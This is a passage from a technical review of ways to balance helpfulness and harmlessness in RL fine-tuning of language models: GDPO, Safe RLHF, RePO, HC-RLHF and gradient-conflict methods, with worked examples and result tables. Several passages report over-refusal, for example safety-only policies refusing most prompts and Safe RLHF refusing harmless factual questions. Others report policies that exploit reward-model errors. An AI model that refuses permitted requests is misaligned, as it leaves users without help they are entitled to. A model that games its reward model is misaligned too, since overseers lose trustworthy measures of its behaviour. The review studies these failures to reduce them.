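| Advantage under GDPO, before batch rescaling | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.04 |

GRPO turns a difference of 0.1 in the totals into a large update towards A, the most cautious response. GDPO scores the three responses as nearly tied, so this prompt has little influence on training compared with prompts where one response is better on both goals.

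GDPO still doesn't rank D first. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within a group amounts to choosing weights, here about 0.53 for help and 0.47 for safety. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) raises the related objection that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and lets conflicting goals interfere with each other in the policy's updates.

GDPO also doesn't help when two equally weighted goals are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. After normalisation, each response's two scores are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added with equal weights, and the policy learns nothing from the group. This contradicts the paper's statement that GDPO would give these responses non-zero advantages.

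### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on using software tools, mathematics and writing code. The table gives some of their results. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct calls | 30.2 | 32.8 |
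| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Correct answers | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Correct answers | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Responses over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Responses over the length limit | 14.2 | 14.3 |

GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and five mathematics benchmarks. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and slightly less accurate in four. The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than figures from a single run.

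A simpler possible fix is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-use task, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on following the required format. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2, which *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites as a recent system trained on several rewards, also uses this version of GRPO. However, Liu and colleagues' result comes from one small model on one task, so it does not show that DeepSeek's training has the same problem.

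The mathematics experiments also showed a limit to weighting. Keeping a response short is easier than getting the answer right, and under both methods the policy earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 changed little. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

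Bai and colleagues found that refusing is a similarly easy way to score well on harmlessness. But the same remedy would be risky here, because if a response got credit for safety only when it was also helpful, a correct refusal of a dangerous request would get none.

Other researchers' results are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of normalising and adding, with the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% when each reward was normalised first and 69.4% when the rewards were added first. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) also found that GDPO beat GRPO at training models to caption images, where the rewards are continuous scores instead of zeros and ones.

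Hu and colleagues found less benefit from GDPO in programming. They trained models of four sizes and averaged their scores over four benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, did better than both at every size. It keeps GRPO's total but divides it by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, which do not depend on the rewards' scales. All responses to a prompt share that divisor, so they rank the same as under GRPO, and only each prompt's influence on training changes.

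None of the GDPO experiments above set helpfulness against harmlessness. In the closest test, Hu and colleagues used CorrGRPO and GRPO, but not GDPO, to train agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. One reward was for finishing the task and the other was for resisting the attack.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 64.8% of tasks on a separate benchmark when there was no attack. Training with GRPO reduced this to 30.0%, while CorrGRPO reduced it only to 59.8%. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, the model scored 42.0% before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. How two rewards are normalised can therefore affect whether safety training makes a model much less useful. The effect was much smaller for the other two models, where CorrGRPO scored 3.3 and 1.3 points higher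 than GRPO on the combined measure.

### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights don't reflect how much the policy has left to learn. Once nearly every response is harmless, the remaining differences in harmlessness scores may be mostly noise. GDPO can make this worse because it rescales every reward to the same spread. In an example from He and colleagues, meaningless fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 that comes from a real difference on the other goal. The noise then reverses the order of two responses.

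Their method, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights for every batch. It measures how much each reward varies relative to its average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. If harmlessness scores averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and helpfulness scores averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the coefficients would be about 0.056 and 0.40. Harmlessness would then get about 12% of the weight and helpfulness about 88%. Developers can also apply fixed multipliers to these weights if one goal matters more.

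He et al. tested SAW on tool use and on summarising Reddit posts, where a language model scored each summary out of ten for quality and for conciseness.

| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B (% correct) | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B (% correct) | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

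SAW improved every average, but by about one point at most. The figures average repeated evaluations of the trained models, so they do not measure variation between training runs. GDPO on its own did slightly worse than GRPO on the 3B model, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. SAW's clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with about 160% to 190% for an earlier method that calculates a separate update for each reward.

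In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a reward less weight as it gets closer to its maximum. They multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ at 1, a harmlessness reward with an s of 0.95 would keep 5% of its original weight, while a helpfulness reward with an s of 0.5 would keep 50%. In mathematics training, the method produced higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons.

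Both methods could weaken harmlessness. A high average harmlessness score may hide a few very harmful responses, and lowering the weight on harmlessness reduces the pressure to remove them. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the policy to preserve a goal it has already learned. If harm returns, the average score falls and the weight recovers, but only after the policy has become worse. Safe RLHF, by contrast, raises the weight on harm whenever average harm exceeds a set limit.

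### One reward model with several outputs

One reward model can process the prompt and response once and output a separate score for each goal, which uses less memory and computing time than running a separate model for each.

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. It adds the four scores with equal weight and uses the total as the reward for GRPO, on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, average scores rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for safety, from 0.53 to 0.66 for actionability, from 0.48 to 0.59 for politeness and from 0.61 to 0.65 for meaningfulness.

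These results provide little evidence about whether several outputs are better than one. The researchers compared the trained policies only with the untrained models, and the scores came from the same reward model used in training. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would also have scored well.

The weights can also depend on the prompt. Paunova describes ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that scores several goals separately and uses a second network to weight the scores for each prompt. In principle, safety can then count for more when a request looks dangerous, as it did with Llama 2's tags, but its weight can change gradually.

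Another option is to weight each output by its reliability. Li, Chen and colleagues studied reward models that score responses against many safety rules. They found that rules with high-entropy ratings, meaning ratings spread widely across the scale, tended to be worse at identifying the response people preferred. Their method, ENCORE, gives those rules less weight. SAW does almost the reverse, giving more weight to rewards that vary more within a batch. The two measures differ, but a wide spread can come from real differences between responses or from unreliable scoring, and neither formula separates these causes.

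## Can safety be a limit instead of a term in a sum?

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Developers can instead set a limit on harm and train the policy to be as helpful as possible within it. They then have to decide how much harm to accept, but not how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of harm.

Dai and colleagues at Peking University built Safe RLHF on this idea in 2023, and researchers were still extending it in 2026.

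### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A limit needs a harm score with a fixed meaning, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators label each response as safe or harmful on its own before ranking the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both responses in a pair could be safe, or both could be harmful.

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which response H is more harmful than response L, its loss is:

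loss = −log sigmoid(c(H) − c(L)) − log sigmoid(s(H) × c(H)) − log sigmoid(s(L) × c(L))

Here c is the cost, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero.

Suppose H is harmful and has a cost of 2, while L is safe and has a cost of −1. The three loss terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but L now has a cost of 2 despite its safe label, and the total rises to 2.18. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

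The first cost model matched the annotators' safety labels 95.6% of the time, and the models from the two later rounds matched them about 85% of the time. All three ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. The rankings seem to matter as well as the labels, since training improved harmlessness much less when Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost.

### How the multiplier enforces the limit

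Ideally, no response would cost more than zero. But a strict limit would have to hold for every response the policy could possibly write, which, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also notes, is hard to achieve with a neural network. Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable weight on cost. PPO trains the policy on this combined score, along with a KL penalty:

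combined score = (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the scores on a similar scale as λ changes. After each policy update, the algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the limit and adjusts λ:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The constant α sets how fast λ changes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and training shifts towards helpfulness.

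The third round of Safe RLHF used a starting λ of 1, an α of 0.04 and a limit of −3. Suppose the average cost is 2, then −1, then −5:

1. The average is 5 above the limit. ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.20, so λ becomes 1.22.
2. The average is 2 above the limit. ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1.22 × 2 to 0.30, so λ becomes 1.35.
3. The average is 2 below the limit. ln λ falls by 0.04 × 1.35 × 2 to 0.19, so λ becomes 1.21.

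The table shows how this affects two invented answers to the same prompt. A full answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1.4, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The scores omit the division by 1 + λ because it does not change which answer scores higher.

| | λ | Full answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| After step 1 | 1.22 | 2.29 | 2.22 |
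| After step 2 | 1.35 | 2.11 | 2.35 |
| After step 3 | 1.21 | 2.31 | 2.21 |

The cautious answer scores higher only after step 2. By step 3 the average cost is within the limit, so the full answer scores higher again, even though its own cost is above zero and the cost model classes it as harmful.

### Results of three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained a new reward model and cost model, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current policy to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

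The share of responses to the test prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. The final model gained 363.86 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

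These are large improvements on both goals, but they do not show what the limit contributed, because Alpaca-7B had no safety training and each round added new labels as well as more optimisation. Two further experiments compared Safe RLHF with simpler ways of using human judgments.

### Comparison with one overall preference

For the first comparison, Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall preference between each pair of first-round responses. They then trained a reward model and a policy in the conventional way, with PPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting policy with Alpaca-7B. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than it did with Safe RLHF.

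Both methods used the same responses, so the difference must come from the labels and how training used them. Safe RLHF changed several things at once, using two rankings instead of one, a safety label for every response, a second scoring model and an adjustable multiplier. Part of its advantage could come from the extra labelling, which gave it more information about each response.

Agreement between annotators shows the effect of asking separate questions on its own. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on an overall preference. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so separate questions raised the margin over guessing from about 12 points to about 19 for helpfulness and 17 for safety. Annotators also matched the researchers' judgments at least 90% of the time with separate questions, but less than 80% of the time with the overall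 question.

Separate questions therefore seem to produce more consistent labels. But some of the disagreement over the single question may come from careful people weighing helpfulness and harm differently, rather than from error. Safe RLHF moves the decision about how to weigh them from the annotators to the developer who sets the limit.

The experiment also tested only one version of single-preference RLHF, so it cannot show whether another version could have reached the same balance as Safe RLHF. For example, if the annotators gave more weight to helpfulness when choosing an overall winner, instructions to put safety first might have produced a more harmless policy.

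### Comparison with seven fixed weights

The second comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight, ν:

combined score = reward − ν × cost

Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 again compared each policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but improved the policy less than Safe RLHF did.

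This is the more direct test of the limit, because both sides used separate judgments of help and harm. The result is surprising because, for any given λ, the constrained objective is a weighted sum plus a constant. Weighted sums can in principle reach every point on the Pareto front of average scores, so some fixed weight should give the same balance as the limit.

Several things could explain why none of the seven did. The best weight may lie between two of the values tested, such as 1 and 2. Real training also stops well short of the ideal solution, so how the weight changes along the way can affect the result. For example, a multiplier that starts high and then falls may remove most of the harm early and leave more of the training for helpfulness.

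The scale of the scores may also have contributed. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ, but the fixed-weight formula does not. If the KL penalty stayed at its usual size, a weight of 100 would make it about 50 times weaker, relative to the scores, than in Safe RLHF with λ at 100. Very high weights could then cause over-optimisation, regardless of how they balance the two goals.

In the experiment, Safe RLHF beat a coarse search over fixed weights on one small model, with GPT-4 as the only judge. A fixed weight that the search missed might match it. Even then, the multiplier would have a practical advantage, because it finds a suitable weight during one training run. Developers still have to choose the limit, and Dai and colleagues tightened theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round.

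### A safe average can hide harmful responses

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the main weakness of a limit on average harm "safety compensation". If one response has a harm score of −10 (safe) and another has a score of 5 (harmful), the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are harmful.

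This seems to have happened when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to the open model Mistral-7B in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Before training, the cost model classed about 31% of responses as harmful, but the average cost was −1.78. That was already below the limit of zero given in their description of the method, so the limit created no pressure to reduce harm further. Training raised the average helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02, but the harmful share barely changed, at about 32%.

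Peng and colleagues proposed rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which replaces each response's cost with the larger of its cost and zero, so a very safe response cannot offset a harmful one. In each batch, the algorithm trains on reward alone for responses with a cost of zero or less, and on reward minus a penalty for the rest. The penalty's weight grows as long as any harmful responses remain, up to a maximum.

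The table shows the results for Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, a newer small model from Meta. The cost model and GPT-4 judged responses to different sets of prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, starting model | – | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
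| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, but 23% of its responses had costs above zero. The version trained with RePO reduced this to 9% and was slightly more helpful. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca-7B one because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model released by its developers.

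RePO penalizes responses that exceed the safety limit but does not guarantee that every response meets it, and some responses still had costs above zero. It also treats all responses with costs below zero as equally safe, so the cost model's errors near zero matter more.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of costs with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD sorts the costs of the policy and of the model before training, each from lowest to highest, and compares the two at each rank. It then adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set level.

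If every rank has equal weight, large safety gains among mild responses could satisfy this rule even if the worst responses became more harmful, because the rule counts only improvements. RAD therefore lets developers give more weight to the worst responses.

In tests on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 93% of responses as safe after Safe RLHF and 92% after RAD with equal weights. A version of RAD that counted only the worst responses reached 97% but was less helpful than Safe RLHF. Another version, with weights that rose exponentially towards the worst responses, reached 96% with similar helpfulness.

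The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exponential version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons, more harmful in 19.9%, and tied in the rest. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. These results, averaged over three training runs, suggest that the modest gain comes from focusing on the worst responses.

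### Statistical guarantees

Even an average limit can fail because training measures the average on a limited sample. A policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which has two stages:

1. Train the policy under a stricter limit, by adding a margin for uncertainty to its measured average cost.
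2. Test the policy on prompts kept out of training, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. Release the policy only if the bound is within the limit.

Suppose the limit is zero and a test of 4,000 responses gives an average cost of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 5. The 90% upper bound is −0.20 + 1.28 × 5 / √4,000, or about −0.10, so the policy passes. If the average were −0.05, the bound would be about 0.05, so the policy would fail and the method would return no model.

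In 30 trials on a small model, HC-RLHF never released a policy that exceeded the limit. Another experiment tested five limits, from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30%. For harmlessness, it rated HC-RLHF's response better on 46% and Safe RLHF's on 29%. The rest were ties.

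The guarantee covers only average cost as measured by the cost model, and it holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. In Safe RLHF, safety labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without those labels, so a policy whose average cost is below zero does not necessarily meet any safety standard set by annotators.

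*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each limited goal its own multiplier and changes the usual alternating updates to the policy and multipliers so that a proof of convergence applies to the final policy. Proofs for the standard method often apply only to an average over training, which is of little use to a developer who has to release one model.

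### Errors in the cost model

All of these methods depend on the cost model correctly identifying harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says it is unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model classed this as unsafe. Such errors would push a policy towards over-refusal, because harmless answers on sensitive subjects would count towards the limit.

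They tested the cost model on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy. It marked only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. It classified only 7% of responses to XSTest correctly. In tests by Peng and colleagues, however, a cost model from the same project classed 90.58% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how each team ran the model or set its threshold may also have mattered.

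Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but have only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero. This count does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which has two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

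CS-RLHF trains the cost model only to classify responses as safe or unsafe. It also replaces Safe RLHF's multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit. Human judges compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 677 to 455 for harmlessness and by 602 to 503 for helpfulness.

That result raises doubts about whether the multiplier has to adjust. But CS-RLHF changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the gain could come from either. Separating their effects would require training a policy with each kind of penalty on the same cost model. CS-RLHF's penalty also depends on average cost, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation.

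Mistakes in Safe RLHF's cost model can affect other projects because its developers released the model and others reuse it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still took its harm scores from a released version in August 2026. Researchers also often use the same family of models to judge the trained policy, so a policy that exploits the cost model's errors will look safer than it is.

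### Newer base models

Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2023, so gains over it may not transfer to models with better starting behaviour. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reran Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared it with Reward Soup, which trains a separate policy for each goal and then averages the policies' parameters.

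GPT-4o rated Reward Soup's responses as more harmless on all three models and more helpful on two of them. Human judges also ranked Reward Soup slightly higher on both goals. Reward Soup combines trained policies rather than scores, so this does not repeat the comparison with fixed weights. The results are still evidence against the idea that an adjustable multiplier reliably gives a better balance than a fixed mixture.

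Safe RLHF also refused 21.2% of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 18.9% for Reward Soup and about 7% for two methods based on DPO. On Mistral-7B, GPT-4o gave Safe RLHF the lowest helpfulness score of any method tested. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Safe RLHF made the same base model more helpful but no less harmful. The method can therefore make a model too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the developer sets it up and how the starting model behaves.

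Training is also expensive, because the developer needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the policy by applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response. Other researchers have adapted the limit to DPO, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that accept images. The published tests of limits on text models described here all used policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger models.

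## What can be done when the two goals pull the model in opposite directions?

Weights and limits determine how much each goal counts. But a policy has only one set of parameters, so a change that makes it more helpful can also make it more harmful. Some methods address this by computing a separate update for each goal and then combining them.

### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a reward is a list of numbers showing how fast the reward rises as each parameter increases. A small step along the gradient raises the reward fastest. Any other small step changes the reward in proportion to the step's dot product with the gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two rewards' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other reward.

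Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.5, 1) for harmlessness. Their dot product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the gradients conflict. The table shows how four possible updates change each reward per unit of step size.

| Update | Direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient only | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −0.50 |
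| Harmlessness gradient only | (−0.5, 1) | −0.50 | +1.25 |
| Plain average | (0.25, 0.5) | +0.25 | +0.38 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0.31, 0.46) | +0.31 | +0.31 |

The plain average improves both goals despite the conflict, but it can fail when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the harmlessness gradient were a tenth as long, at (−0.05, 0.1), the average would raise helpfulness by 0.475 but lower harmlessness by 0.019.

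The last row of the table uses the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It considers every weighted average of the gradients, a set known as their convex hull, and picks the shortest. For two conflicting gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on g₁ is:

(|g₂|² − g₁ · g₂) / |g₁ − g₂|²

Here that is (1.25 + 0.5) / 3.25, or about 0.54. The resulting vector has the same dot product with both gradients, so both rewards rise equally. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step can improve both goals, and training stops.

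MGDA has its own problem with unequal gradients because it favors the shorter one. When the harmlessness gradient is a tenth as long as the helpfulness gradient, MGDA gives it 94% of the weight and raises each reward by only 0.009. A gradient often shrinks because the policy has little left to learn about that goal, so a nearly finished goal can slow progress on one that still needs work.

A simpler rule protects only harmlessness. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of a task's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. In the example, this changes the helpfulness gradient from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), which raises helpfulness by 0.8 and leaves harmlessness unchanged. The method then adds a multiple of the safety gradient so safety improves too.

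In practice, the gradients for different goals do not always conflict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared safety and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they sometimes pointed in opposing directions. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. The gradients for these goals mostly did not conflict, yet in 19 of 30 runs accuracy fell well below its peak while another goal improved. Correcting gradient conflict would therefore not prevent every case in which performance on one goal falls as another improves.

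### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) divides each gradient by its length before applying MGDA. With the short harmlessness gradient from the example, the update becomes (0.28, 0.45), which raises helpfulness by 0.28 and harmlessness by 0.03. Both improve, and helpfulness, which has more left to gain, improves faster. A second version divides by the squared length, which increases this difference.

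With only two goals, GAPO gives the rescaled gradients equal weight, because the shortest weighted average of two equally long vectors is their midpoint.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, using PPO and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF team's dataset, and evaluated on that dataset and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The harmlessness score is the cost model's output with its sign reversed, so higher is safer.

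| Training | PKU: helpful | PKU: harmless | PKU: safe (%) | HH: helpful | HH: harmless | HH: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75.17 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88 | 9.44 | −5.02 | 51.25 |
| PPO, safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48 | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.83 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35 | 7.62 | 5.70 | 75.82 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64 | 10.90 | 8.22 | 84.00 |
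| GAPO, length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82 | 12.56 | 9.82 | 89.49 |
| GAPO, squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19 | 12.87 | 9.58 | 88.88 |

Training on one goal alone made the model much worse at the other. The safety-only policy refused most prompts, which explains its near-perfect safety and very low helpfulness. GAPO improved both helpfulness and safety on both datasets. On HH-RLHF it scored higher for helpfulness than the policy trained on helpfulness alone, perhaps because that policy's behavior transferred poorly to prompts from another dataset.

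The large lead over Safe RLHF is weak evidence about gradient conflict, because Mistral-7B already met Safe RLHF's cost limit before training. MGDA is a fairer comparison. Rescaling the gradients by length raised the share of safe responses by 4 to 5 percentage points compared with MGDA and slightly improved helpfulness.

These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so they could partly reflect over-optimisation. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting model on 129 ordinary requests and 83 dangerous ones. The version of GAPO that divides by length again did better than Safe RLHF, and clearly better than the version that divides by squared length.

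The balance between the two goals was calculated from only the last layer's gradients to save memory. The proof that each small step improves the model on both goals assumes the full gradients, so in practice a step could still make the model worse on one goal.

### Correcting a weighted sum without overshooting

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from a weighted sum of the two goals' gradients, so a developer can make one goal count more than the other. It then adds a correction that favours whichever goal would gain least. A constant, c, limits the correction's length to a fraction of the weighted sum's length.

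*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to DPO. Its method, RACO, gives each goal its own preference pairs and DPO loss. The paper found that ordinary CAGrad often corrected too far towards the goal with the smaller weight, so RACO adds a step to prevent this.

Take the original gradients, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. With c at 0.8, a value Chen and colleagues used for some models, an update works as follows:

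1. Add the weighted gradients, which gives (0.7, 0.2).
2. Find the mix of gradients that most helps the goal that would gain least. This puts 0.11 on helpfulness and 0.89 on harmlessness.
3. Clip each number in the mix so that it does not exceed the developer's weight. The mix becomes 0.11 and 0.2.
4. Rescale the clipped mix to 0.8 times the length of the weighted sum, and add it to the weighted sum.

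| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.70 | −0.15 |
| CAGrad, without step 3 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| RACO, with step 3 | +0.74 | +0.41 |

The weighted sum makes the model more harmful. CAGrad fixes that but improves the two goals equally, although the developer gave helpfulness four times the weight. Clipping keeps most of the gain in harmlessness and restores the priority of helpfulness. The clipped step is also about 20% longer than CAGrad's, which accounts for part of clipping's larger total gain.

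Chen and colleagues proved two results about clipping. First, if the learning rate is small enough, training can settle only where the weighted loss is flat and no small step can improve every goal. Second, with two goals, clipping never weakens the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss at each step, and often strengthens it. Neither result guarantees that every step improves both goals. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also settles where that loss is flat, so the proofs do not show that RACO produces a better final model.

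Chen and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model, using the same range of weights for all three. They first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, people preferred the longer summary. With unequal weights, the other two methods generally improved the goal with more weight but worsened the other, while RACO improved both and had the best Pareto front on both models.

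The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments used Qwen3-4B and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. RACO generally had a better Pareto front here too. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared RACO's responses with those of the other two methods. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time across eight comparisons. At equal weights, it won 47% to 71% of the time, and less than half the time in three of the eight. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, where chance alone could shift a win rate by about 11 points, so many of these differences are too small to be reliable.

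Clipping made the most difference when the two goals were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, and little difference when they were weighted equally. This fits the explanation that ordinary CAGrad overshoots when one goal has a small weight.

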